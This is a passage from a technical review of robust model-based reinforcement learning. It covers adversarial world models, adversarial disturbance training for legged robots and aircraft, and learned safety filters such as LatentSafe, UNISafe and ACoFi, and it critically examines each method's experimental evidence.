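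The ROMI paper presents its target as the exact worst case over all models whose average distance from the best fit is at most ξ, but the two aren't equal in general. A limit on the average would let the adversary move one next state by more than ξ, for example off a cliff, if it left the others alone. ROMI's search moves no state by more than ξ, so it covers a smaller set of models than the definition allows.

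ROMI has the highest total in the table, but Count-MORL, which uses no adversary, comes within 3% of it. On these benchmarks, an adversarial model works well for avoiding model errors, but simple penalties have done about as well.

ARMOR, a related method that He (2023) describes in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, changes what the adversary minimises. It solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P' \in \mathcal{P}}\ \bigl[\, J(\pi; P') - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}; P') \,\bigr]$$

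where π_ref is a reference policy, such as the controller already in use. Copying the reference gives a difference of zero in every model, so the best policy has a worst-case difference of at least zero. If the true dynamics are in the set, the new policy is then at least as good as the old one. A false threat that costs both policies the same cancels out, so it can't scare the agent away from an improvement. The price is that the agent may keep a weakness that the reference policy shares.

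### A second network that distorts the predictions

D4RL scores a policy in the same simulator that produced its training data. A high score therefore means that the policy performed well despite the errors in its learned model. The benchmark doesn't test whether the policy can handle changes such as a heavier robot or a slippery floor. Herremans and colleagues trained for such changes in 2024 with RMBPO, in which the agent collects its own data as it learns.

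RMBPO leaves the fitted model alone. A second network, g, receives the current state, the action and the model's predicted distribution, and outputs a shifted distribution in which the agent then practises. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(g \,\|\, \widehat{P}\bigr) + \eta\, \ln g(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl(r + \gamma V(s')\bigr) \right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the left measures how far the shifted distribution is from the model's prediction, and is zero when the two are identical. The other term makes valuable outcomes less likely, as in RAMBO, and η sets its strength. Because the two networks train separately, a strong adversary can't worsen the model's fit to the data.

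On the Hopper, the second network learned distortions that make physical sense. It sped up the torso's rotation, which makes the robot easier to topple, and slowed the leg and thigh joints that the agent uses for control. It also lowered the forward speed, which the agent's reward depends on.

Herremans and colleagues trained three agents per method in the normal simulator, then tested them after changing the mass of an inverted pendulum, the torso mass and friction of the Hopper and Walker2D, and the strength of random noise in the motor commands. RMBPO beat MBPO, the same algorithm without the second network, in most of these tests. It often did worse than RARL, an older method whose adversary can push the robot in the simulator during training. The researchers had expected RARL to have this advantage because RMBPO never alters the simulator.

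These gains under disturbance come from a small test with three agents per method, so one lucky training run can noticeably move the average. Herremans and colleagues altered the same physical properties as the RARL study to avoid picking favourable conditions. That is a fair precaution, but each change is a single number that stays fixed for a whole run.

There is a more basic difficulty with the KL penalty, which measures distance from the learned model and in units of the model's own uncertainty. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is

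$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{(\text{shift})^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A divergence of 0.02 therefore permits a shift of 0.2σ. If the model predicts a drone's height with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the adversary can shift the prediction by 2 mm, and if the standard deviation is 10 cm, by 2 cm. So the adversary is weakest where the model's estimated uncertainty is smallest, even if that estimate is wrong. In a simulator with no randomness, an accurate model would leave the adversary almost no room, and Herremans and colleagues had to add a little noise to the actions to make the uncertainty set well defined. A heavier payload changes the drone's motion by an amount that does not depend on σ. The altered robots in these tests may well have been outside the set that the agent trained against, in which case its robustness to them was a useful side effect of the training.

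### The policy as leader

RAMBO updates the policy and the model in turn, each as though the other stood still. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the interaction as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. In their algorithm, ROMBRL, the policy leads. If θ stands for the policy's weights and φ*(θ) for the worst model against that policy, the leader follows

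$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}$$

The direct term ∂J/∂θ is the change in score if the model stays fixed, and the response term after it is the change caused by the model's reaction. ROMBRL also adjusts λ during training to keep the model within a set radius of the best fit. The model has to learn much faster than the policy for this to work. When both learned equally fast on one Hopper dataset, the score collapsed to about 3.

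On one Walker2D dataset, Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the update. Alternating updates gave the lowest return. Accounting for the model's response with λ fixed raised the return slightly, and also accounting for the adjustment of λ raised it a lot.

The response term's large effect is surprising, because the term would be zero if the model had fully reached the worst case. At the score's minimum, small changes to the model that stay within the set don't alter the score to first order. The term can matter only before the model reaches that minimum, or because of the approximations ROMBRL uses to compute it. Its large effect therefore suggests that the inner minimum was some way from exact during training.

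Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee much like the one for fixed data sets, assuming the true dynamics are in the uncertainty set. For continuous states, they derive a sufficient radius in the limit where every recorded state and action recurs indefinitely often, but exact repeats are rare in continuous data. In the experiments they set the radius to 10 everywhere, which allows a typical shift of about 4.5 standard deviations by the formula for normal distributions above.

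### Tests with noise

To test robustness, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the simulated robots' movements, with a standard deviation of 5% of each change in state. The table gives average scores over nine D4RL datasets.

| Method | Protection | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | adversarial model | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | penalty for uncertain predictions | 95.9 | 85.3 |
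| RORL | robust training without a model | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| CQL | cautious value estimates, no model | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| RAMBO | adversarial model | 82.7 | 66.0 |

Under noise, ROMBRL lost none of its score, while RAMBO lost a fifth, more than MOBILE or CQL did. On these figures, an adversarial model that protects against gaps in the data does not by itself protect against noise.

However, the two columns come from different training runs. Chen and colleagues took the other methods' noise-free scores from a public repository and ran the noisy tests themselves, so the drops include any difference in training. Walker2D lowers RAMBO's noisy average the most, with scores of 13.7 and 19.5 on two datasets. RAMBO was also erratic on that robot without noise. In the original experiments, one setting on the second of those datasets averaged 31.7, with a standard deviation of 50 between runs. Some of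 the apparent fragility may therefore come from unstable training.

The noise is also a mild test because it is random and averages out over many steps, whereas an adversary or a heavier torso would push in the same direction throughout. At 10% noise, ROMBRL still led on all four Hopper datasets, though on one it scored only 105.0 to RORL's 104.7. At 20%, the score fell with a small radius and recovered with a larger one.

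Chen and colleagues ran a second set of tests on a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion. The controller had to make the plasma's density, rotation and pressure follow the course they took in real experiments. ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47, against 68 for CQL, 156 for MOBILE and 168 for RAMBO. ROMBRL had the lowest error on density and rotation, while EDAC, a method that learns without a model, had the lowest on pressure.

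The "true" tokamak in these tests was a learned model, a group of neural networks fitted to data from the DIII-D machine. The same networks generated the training recordings, so effects missing from them can't affect any score. All methods used the settings from a Walker2D dataset, one of the two on which RAMBO had done badly, so RAMBO may have been at a disadvantage.

### Comparison with a known worst case

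*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) tests whether the trained adversary finds the dangers that really exist, which none of the experiments above does. The problem is small enough that the true answer can be computed. A simulated car must avoid a circle using only images. In one version, a hidden disturbance can reverse the steering at any step. In the other, it pushes the car sideways or along its path.

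Seo and Bajcsy's adversary, LUCID, shifts the predicted latent state within two limits. One is a KL radius, as in RMBPO. The other excludes latent states that look unlike the training data, because the adversary could otherwise create false threats by pushing the model into states where its predictions are meaningless. Seo and Bajcsy set both limits with conformal prediction, a statistical method. Using 1,000 drives held back from training, it sets each limit so that a new drive from the same conditions has at least a 99% probability of staying within it throughout.

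The table compares LUCID with planning on the model's average prediction and with taking the worst of ten random predictions. An unsafe state is one from which the worst disturbance can force a crash.

| Disturbance | Method | Unsafe states missed | Safe states called unsafe | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed steering | average prediction | 13.0% | 0.6% | 11.4% |
| Reversed steering | worst of ten | 2.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
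| Reversed steering | LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Pushes | average prediction | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| Pushes | worst of ten | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
| Pushes | LUCID | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

The two middle columns count missed threats and false threats. Planning on the average missed a third of the unsafe states when the car was pushed. Taking the worst of ten samples found nearly all of them but also classed 16% of the safe states as unsafe. LUCID missed somewhat more threats than the worst-of-ten method yet had the fewest failures, probably because an agent that classes too many states as unsafe is left with no good action.

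This is the best evidence so far that an adversary inside a learned model can approximate the true worst case. However, the data were favourable because the car's training drives and the held-back drives both included the disturbances, applied at random. The model could therefore learn the disturbances' effects, and the calibration could measure the extent of those effects.

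## Does training against simulated disturbances help physical machines?

Most of the adversaries described so far altered a learned model's predictions. More often, the adversary acts in a simulator that engineers have written from the laws of mechanics. Such a simulator also has errors, but engineers can often list them and guess their size. For example, a mass may be 10% off, or the equations may leave out a delay in the motors. A neural network can be wrong in ways that nobody would list, such as predicting that a ball will pass through the top of a cup. Success with a hand-written simulator is therefore only indirect evidence about learned models. Only the last experiment below, in which a four-legged robot learns a model of its own movements, provides direct evidence.

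### An opponent that pushes

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. Suppose a hovering drone carries a 0.2 kg payload that its simulator leaves out. The motors then have to work against an extra downward force of about 2 N. An agent that has learned to hover under any push of up to 2 N can therefore hover with the payload.

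RARL trains two neural networks, an agent and an adversary, in turn. The agent first practises for some iterations against a fixed adversary. Then the agent stays fixed while the adversary learns to push in ways that lower the agent's reward, and the cycle repeats. The adversary has to keep learning because the agent could otherwise adapt to one particular pattern of pushes. The designer chooses where the adversary can push and how hard. On the Hopper it pushes the foot, and on the HalfCheetah it pushes the torso and both feet.

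Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with the adversary and 50 without. Even when tested with no disturbance, the best HalfCheetah policy scored 5,444 with adversarial training and 5,093 without. The best Hopper policies scored about the same. When the researchers changed the robots' mass and friction after training, the adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their reward. The adversary had pushed only the Hopper's foot, but the policies trained against it also coped better with a heavier or lighter torso, so their robustness extended somewhat beyond the forces they had trained against.

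Every test ran in the MuJoCo simulator, although transfer to real robots was one of the paper's motivations. The comparison policies trained without disturbances, so the experiment doesn't show that the pushes had to be adversarial. Random pushes might have helped as much.

### The case for random disturbances

The usual alternative is domain randomisation, which roboticists use widely to transfer policies from simulators to machines. In each practice run, the simulator draws random values for properties such as mass, friction and sensor noise, and the agent learns to do well on average across them.

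Training against simulated disturbances works better for lasting errors, such as a wrong mass, than for random pushes, which largely cancel out, like the noise in the ROMBRL tests. A hundred equal pushes, each randomly to the left or right, typically add up to a net of about ten pushes in one direction, while an adversary can point all hundred the same way.

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a simulated small aircraft while an adversary changed the six coefficients that determine the air's forces on it. This controller was more robust than one trained with random changes. The researchers used flight data to limit the size and speed of the changes, which is a sensible way to choose an uncertainty set. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance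 Attenuation* (2025) tested a simulated quadrotor in random winds of up to 20 m/s. Because both papers tested only in simulation, neither shows that adversarial training helps a real aircraft.

### Two real pendulums

In *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021) tested controllers on two physical machines, a cartpole and a Furuta pendulum. In a Furuta pendulum, a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pendulum swings freely from its end. On both machines, the controller has to swing the pendulum up and balance it. The hand-written simulator used rigid-body equations of motion and the manufacturer's figures for each machine.

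A neural network learns V(x), the best worst-case reward that the controller can achieve from state x. Because the equations are known, the adversary doesn't need training of its own. The most harmful small change to the state is a step straight down the slope of V:

$$\xi = -\alpha\, \frac{\nabla V(x)}{\lVert \nabla V(x) \rVert}$$

where α limits the size of the step. Similar formulas give the worst changes to the controller's action, to its observation and to physical parameters such as masses, which may be up to 15% off. The algorithm, robust fitted value iteration, applies all four kinds of change together while it learns V across the whole range of positions and speeds.

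Lutter and colleagues compared it with a version without adversaries and with two standard learning methods, SAC and PPO, each with and without randomised physical parameters. The table shows results on the unmodified machines. The reward penalises both distance from the upright position and control effort, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Protection | Cartpole: success | Cartpole: reward | Furuta: success | Furuta: reward |
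|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | four adversaries | 100% | −74 | 100% | −278 |
| Value iteration | none | 73% | −144 | 100% | −82 |
| SAC | randomised parameters | 40% | −296 | 100% | −92 |
| SAC | none | 53% | −145 | 100% | −351 |
| PPO | randomised parameters | 40% | −144 | 100% | −81 |
| PPO | none | 0% | −184 | 60% | −755 |

The two versions of value iteration differ only in the adversaries, so they give the cleanest comparison. In simulation, the robust version did slightly worse on the cartpole (−27 against −24). On the real cartpole, it succeeded every time and roughly halved the loss. On the real Furuta pendulum, however, its loss was more than three times the other version's.

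Both results occur because the robust controller responds to small deviations with nearly full motor force. The cartpole's drive has static friction and some play between its gears, and strong actions overcome them. The Furuta pendulum is light and has very little friction, so the same strong actions made it chatter while balancing. Lutter and colleagues attribute the chattering to small delays in the control loop, an error that their adversaries did not cover. About 90% of the control effort went into balancing. The swing-up itself was robust and hardly changed when they attached weights to the pendulum, while the other controllers' movements became erratic. Preparing the controller for a wrong mass had therefore made it more sensitive to delay.

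Randomising the parameters clearly helped on the Furuta pendulum, where uncertain parameters are the main source of error. On the cartpole, the main errors are friction and play in the drive, which the randomisation left out. There it raised PPO's success rate but lowered SAC's. A SAC variant with randomised parameters and a narrower range of starting positions succeeded every time on the cartpole, but with a reward of −395. The adversaries could make a wider range of changes. For example, an adversary that alters actions can roughly imitate a drive that sticks. The advantage of robust value iteration may therefore come partly from the kinds of error it included, rather than from choosing the worst ones.

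Lutter and colleagues also tried an online version, which learned only from states that its current controller reached. With adversaries of the same strength, it failed both tasks in simulation. The adversaries kept the pendulum from balancing, so the controller never received the reward for balancing it. The online version began to fail when the adversaries exceeded 30% of their full strength on the cartpole, or 10% on the Furuta pendulum.

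### Falls that recur on the robot

An adversary can also search for weaknesses in a finished controller. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal this way. The controller had performed well in an underground robotics competition and rarely failed in the field. The researchers trained an adversary in simulation to give the robot awkward steering commands and to falsify its estimate of its orientation. They limited how large these disturbances could be and how quickly they could vary. Orientation errors of almost 3 degrees also occur when the robot walks across a flat floor.

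In both simulation and reality, the robot stayed upright with errors of up to 2 degrees but lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees. A safety stop halted the real robot before it hit the ground. The agreement is encouraging, though two error sizes are a coarse test. The test also favoured the simulator, because Shi and colleagues could feed the same kinds of false readings and commands to the real robot through its software, so only the body's response could differ. They did not try the adversary's physical pushes on the real robot, because they couldn't reproduce them accurately.

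The usual random tests would have missed such weaknesses. On a simpler simulated controller, four standard kinds of push test never made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, while a learned adversary with the same force limit always did. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot with a joystick, and three succeeded.

The adversary's reward also affected which failures it found. When Shi and colleagues rewarded it for lowering the controller's score, as in a zero-sum game, it made the robot walk inaccurately but not fall. It made the robot fall only when they rewarded it for falls and instability. A low worst-case score therefore doesn't always mean a dangerous failure, and an adversary that searches for one may miss the other.

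Shi and colleagues then continued training the ANYmal controller in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary instead of random disturbances. Afterwards, newly trained adversaries could not topple the robot in simulation or in reality, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot kept its balance with the retrained controller but had lost it with the original. The controller's accuracy in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s. They warn, however, that using the adversary in too many practice runs can make a robot overly conservative.

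The protection may also extend only to the attacks that the adversary was allowed to use. In a simulated example, Shi and colleagues trained a controller to resist sideways pushes in only one direction. When they then allowed both directions, a new adversary toppled the robot by pushing mostly in the direction left out of training.

*Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports a similar transfer for a camera-guided robot arm. Its researchers designed misleading surface patterns in simulation, under varied lighting, and put them on real objects in front of a Fetch robot that was supposed to reach for something else. The objects misled the real robot too, though slightly less than in simulation, because lighting, shadows and print quality differed. A failure found in simulation can therefore also occur on a physical robot, but the experiment doesn't show that training against it would help.

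### A humanoid on real terrain

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest physical comparison of adversarial training with domain randomisation, in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*. They trained walking policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in a hand-written simulator. One policy trained under random disturbances to its sensors, terrain map and motors. The other trained against an adversary that applied the same kinds of disturbance within the same limits. They then ran each policy 20 times on each of five real terrains.

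| Terrain | Success with random disturbances | Success with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Altogether, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 90 of 100 trials and the other in 64. Chance variation between trials is very unlikely to explain a difference this large, but repeated trials of one policy don't show how much the result varies between training runs. The adversarial training also started from a policy that could already walk, so the extra training might account for some of the difference.

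The robot trained with random disturbances often tripped on thin ridges where terrains met, because its terrain map could not show them. The robot trained against an adversary coped better. The adversary had distorted its terrain map during training, which may have taught it not to rely on the map completely. That would let it handle a real obstacle even if the simulator had not contained it.

Zhang and colleagues penalized their adversary for every time step at which it attacked, so it mostly left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked when the robot was vulnerable, for example as it began to climb stairs. They compared this adversary with one that attacked constantly, but only in simulation. As they raised the limits on the disturbances, the policy trained against constant attacks did worse in calm conditions than the one trained with random disturbances. They attribute this to the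 robot learning to be defensive all the time. When the penalty was too large, the adversary attacked so rarely that the robot learned little from it.

### A better simulator can help more

Building a more accurate simulator is another way to prepare a robot for the real world. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025) tested both this approach and adversarial training on TopA, a two-legged robot whose knee and ankle are mechanically linked. Many simulators leave out such linkages. They trained one policy without the linkage, one with it, and one with both the linkage and an adversary. Then they pushed the simulated robot steadily for up to 10 seconds.

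The average time before a fall was 4.8 seconds without the linkage, 8.5 with it, and 9.7 with both the linkage and the adversary. The better simulator therefore added about three times as much as the adversary did. Tests stopped at 10 seconds, so the adversary could add at most 1.5 seconds, which exaggerates this difference. In a harder test with very erratic steering commands, adversarial training raised the number of successful runs from 12 to 73 out of 100.

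Adversarial training again increased the effort of moving. On the five movements that both policies with the linkage completed, the adversarially trained one used 5% to 12% more motor torque. It also followed commands slightly less accurately when walking backwards, though it did better on the other movements. The real TopA can walk, but Maslennikov and colleagues compared the policies only in simulation, so their results don't show how much the adversary helps the physical robot.

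### Pushing a robot while it learns its own model

In *LiRA*, Kobayashi (2024) learned a model from a real four-legged robot instead of using a simulator. The robot already had a basic walking controller. During training, software made it move as though horizontal forces were pushing on its body. The model learned to predict what would happen next, and a sampling planner used it to choose the robot's step length and how stiffly it responded.

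Unlike adversaries inside learned models, such as RAMBO's, this one disturbs the real robot, so the recorded consequences are real and cannot include an impossible crash. It also selects disturbances that make the model's predictions worse, rather than ones that lower the robot's reward, so a harmful push that the model easily predicts would not serve its objective.

To control the adversary's strength, LiRA compares two predictions of the next state s′ and reward r. One knows the disturbance d, and the other, which the planner uses, doesn't. The algorithm aims to satisfy

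$$\ln \widehat{P}(s', r \mid s, a, d) \;-\; \ln \widehat{P}(s', r \mid s, a) \;\le\; \rho$$

The left side measures how much the hidden push worsens the prediction. Kobayashi sets ρ = 1.5, which allows knowledge of the push to make the observed outcome at most about 4.5 times as likely. If the difference exceeds ρ, a weight λ rises towards 1 and moves the adversary towards mild random noise. If it is smaller, λ falls towards 0 and the adversary grows stronger. On the real robot, λ also depends on the state, so the adversary can be weaker when the robot is already off balance.

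Strong disturbances at the start of training would do harm because the model can't yet predict ordinary movement. A robot that keeps falling collects little data about how to walk and may break. While Kobayashi was debugging the system, an excessive disturbance tipped the robot over and damaged its frame. In separate simulations with a worm-like robot, training against an adversary that was always at full strength produced policies that did poorly even under mild noise.

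LiRA kept the disturbances to the four-legged robot mild for about the first 40 minutes of training and then increased them. Kobayashi tested the robot before training, after 40 minutes and after 80 minutes, using periodic imaginary forces of about 30 N and 150 N. The larger force was close to the robot's weight. After 40 minutes, the robot withstood the small force but lost its balance when it tried to stay in place under the large one. After 80 minutes, it softened its response to the large force and walked in the direction of the push. It did the same when a person pulled it in each of four directions.

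When people pulled on the robot, what it had learned from simulated forces carried over to real ones. It's less clear how much the adversary contributed, because the 80-minute model had also seen twice as much data as the 40-minute one. Kobayashi considered both mild noise alone and a full-strength adversary unsuitable for training this robot, so the experiment had no comparison robot with the same amount of practice. The return also rose only slightly, from 682 to 703.

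LiRA is evidence that a learned model becomes more useful when its training data include strong disturbances, but it doesn't test whether the worst cases an adversary finds inside a learned model are real. The automatic tuning of λ also worked poorly when Kobayashi extended training to 120 minutes. The disturbances became more aggressive and the robot fell more often, but λ rose too slowly to restrain the disturbances. Kobayashi suspects that the growing store of ordinary data had diluted the few recordings of bad cases, so the tuning rule reacted to them too weakly.

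## Do safety filters computed inside a world model protect real robots?

Engineers can add a safety filter to protect a robot from an agent's mistakes without retraining the agent. The filter is a separate program that checks each action before the robot executes it and overrides any action that would make a failure unavoidable. The same filter can check actions from a learned policy, a planner or a person with a joystick. However, it has to predict what each action will lead to, and if it uses a learned model to do this, it can be wrong in the same situations as a planner that uses that model.

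### The point of no return

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for working out when failure becomes unavoidable. The engineer first defines a margin ℓ(s), which is negative if the robot has failed in state s. For a drone flying towards a wall, ℓ could be the distance to the wall. The safety value V(s) is the lowest margin that the robot will reach from state s if it does everything it can to stay safe. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation

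$$V(s) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so later successes can make up for a crash. V keeps only the lowest margin, so they can't.

Suppose the drone covers 6 m per step and can reduce this by 1 m at every step. Once it starts braking, it travels another 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 m. At 20 m from the wall, V is 5. At 12 m, V is −3, so a crash is already unavoidable. The filter allows the agent's action if V would be above a small threshold in the next state. Otherwise, it applies the action that leads to the highest V, which here is braking.

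This equation takes the minimum over time, not over disturbances, so a filter based on it accounts for wind only if f does.

### Learning a filter from camera images

Calculating V exactly requires known dynamics and only a few state variables. Lifting an open bag of sweets with a robot arm meets neither condition, because it is hard to write down how the bag folds or when the sweets will slide out. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, computed a filter for such tasks, LatentSafe, entirely inside a world model. They trained the world model on recorded images and actions, and trained a classifier to recognise failures from the latent state. The classifier's output serves as the margin. They then used reinforcement learning to learn V and a fallback policy from the world model's predicted sequences, without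 further practice on the robot.

They first tested LatentSafe on a simulated Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer, and which had to avoid a round obstacle. This problem is small enough to solve exactly, so they could check the filter against the true set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. With 2,000 recorded drives of random steering, LatentSafe misclassified 2.4% of states. A filter trained in the same way on the true dynamics misclassified 1.9%. From 250 starting states in which a crash was avoidable, LatentSafe's fallback policy avoided it in 240 and the other filter's in 246. So when the data cover the task well, replacing the true dynamics with a world model makes the filter only slightly worse.

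Nakamura and colleagues then trained LatentSafe for a real arm handling an open bag of Skittles, using 1,300 recordings, 150 of which were demonstrations of spilling. To test the filter, they trained a clumsy policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. When the bag was actually open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved only one Skittle each. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs. The filter also didn't interfere with a careful policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

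To test how far this protection extended, Nakamura and colleagues had the arm repeat a recorded spill with changes to the bag or table. The filter still prevented the spill when the Skittles bag was a different colour or the table had a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one, the filter started to intervene before the spill but couldn't stop it. The researchers suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to familiar ones, but the model's predictions didn't match how the new bags moved. They also say that the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict.

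### A hazard that the model makes disappear

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows that a filter can miss a hazard that is absent from the world model's training recordings. In one experiment, a Dubins car had to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but no recorded drive entered the rectangle. When the world model predicted a drive into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped from there to a safe place. A filter trained on these predictions treats the rectangle as safe.

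The safety Bellman equation makes this worse because it takes the maximum over actions. If one action leads to an imaginary escape, V is high, however dangerous the other actions are. The high value then spreads backwards to every state from which the car can reach the rectangle. The fallback policy, which should prevent failures, may even exploit the model by steering into the rectangle to get away from the circle.

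Missing data can also make a filter classify safe states as unsafe. In another test by Nakamura and colleagues, the recordings contained no right turns, and LatentSafe classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

Seo and colleagues propose a filter called UNISafe, which treats the model's ignorance as a hazard. They train an ensemble of small networks to predict the next latent state and measure the disagreement u between them, using a formula meant to exclude disagreement due to ordinary randomness. The disagreement becomes an extra state variable, and the margin becomes

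$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(\varepsilon - u)\bigr\}$$

where z is the latent state, κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. The robot now fails if it either reaches a known failure or takes a step on which the networks disagree by more than ε. Since V looks ahead, the filter also avoids states from which such steps are unavoidable.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

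UNISafe blocks familiar actions if ε is too low, and the imaginary escapes return if ε is too high. Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, the statistical method that also sets the limits on the adversary LUCID.

Suppose an engineer has held back 99 recorded runs and computed one disagreement score for each. The score of a new run of the same kind is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. The engineer can therefore set the threshold at the 95th smallest of the 99 scores, and the new score will have at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This works for any distribution of scores and any quality of model. It requires only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when they are independent draws from the same source.

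UNISafe scores each run by a disagreement level that only a small share of the run's steps exceed. With the settings for the block task below, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the steps in a new run from the same source exceed ε. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how many unfamiliar or dangerous steps go unnoticed, because the calibration runs contain no examples of such steps.

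On the Dubins car with few recordings near the obstacle, LatentSafe misclassified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. This advantage disappeared when the data improved: with 500 random drives added to the 1,000 careful ones, both filters had a balanced accuracy of 97%. Seo and colleagues made the task easier for UNISafe by using the car's true position to switch off the disagreement penalty outside the map, where the penalty would have made the filter too cautious.

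### Plucking blocks

In the larger simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 random starts, a policy trained with DreamerV3, a widely used world-model method, failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with LatentSafe and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe left 8% of runs incomplete, against 1% for each alternative, but still had the highest success rate, at 72%.

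The table adds results for a policy that imitates demonstrations, and for blocks of varied size, weight and friction.

| Policy | Blocks | Failures, no filter | Failures, LatentSafe | Failures, UNISafe | Incomplete, no filter | Incomplete, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | standard | 41% | 30% | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| Imitation | standard | 44% | 51% | 15% | 4% | 28% |
| DreamerV3 | varied | 52% | 49% | 22% | 0% | 14% |
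| Imitation | varied | 58% | 62% | 31% | 25% | 31% |

LatentSafe increased the number of failures when it protected the imitation policy, so a filter can do harm if its fallback actions rely on wrong predictions. UNISafe reduced failures in every row but usually left more runs unfinished. A version that didn't try to separate ignorance from randomness reduced failures on the first task to 18% but left 28% of runs incomplete, so the failure rate alone is a poor way to compare filters.

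### Jenga on a real arm

Seo and colleagues also trained both filters for a real arm that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower, using 720 recordings, including 90 of collapses. They replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, with a filter checking each action. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe, although they had given LatentSafe a stricter threshold to help it.

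This is a large difference on real hardware, but replays are a favourable test for a filter. A replayed sequence doesn't react to the filter, so once the filter has moved the arm, the remaining actions may miss the tower. A policy or a person would try again and might find another way to knock it over. The replays also contain only failures, so a filter that froze the arm would score perfectly. UNISafe didn't freeze the arm. It overrode only 19% of the steps, and a human operator could still tilt and extract blocks while using it. Seo and colleagues describe the operator's attempts but don't count them.

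The UNISafe paper also states that the method assumes no unknown disturbances while the robot is running. UNISafe was designed to handle gaps in the data, and a change in the environment may not show up as a gap.

### Adjusting the filter while the robot runs

A robot can often tell that something has changed by comparing its predictions with what happens next. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses such a comparison in a filter called ACoFi. After each step, ACoFi uses the new observation to recalculate the safety value of the last action. If earlier estimates were too high, the filter raises the threshold at which it takes over.

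Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't apply directly, because successive steps of a run aren't exchangeable. ACoFi uses adaptive conformal inference instead. The engineer chooses a target rate α, say 20%, at which errors may exceed the filter's allowance. At each step, the allowance is a level that a share of about α_t of the past errors exceeded, and α_t changes by the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

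where err is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 if it didn't. With λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and makes the next allowance larger. A hit raises α_t by 0.01 and makes the allowance smaller. If α_t falls to zero, the allowance becomes unlimited and no further miss is possible, so α_t can't drift far. In the long run there must be about four hits for every miss, whatever sequence of errors the robot meets.

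In simulated driving tests, ACoFi kept the learned safety value higher than a fixed threshold did. On the harder task, the number of steps with a negative value fell from 140 to 20 per 1,000 under the strictest setting. But the car reached only 0.8 goals per run, compared with 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 with no filter. Huriot and colleagues counted violations using the learned value rather than actual collisions, so the score doesn't reveal when that value is wrong about a hazard.

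Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, base their adjustment on the model's prediction error instead. At each step, their filter measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new image. Adaptive conformal inference converts the recent distances into a radius q, and the filter considers every latent state within q of the next prediction. Its safety value is the worst in that set:

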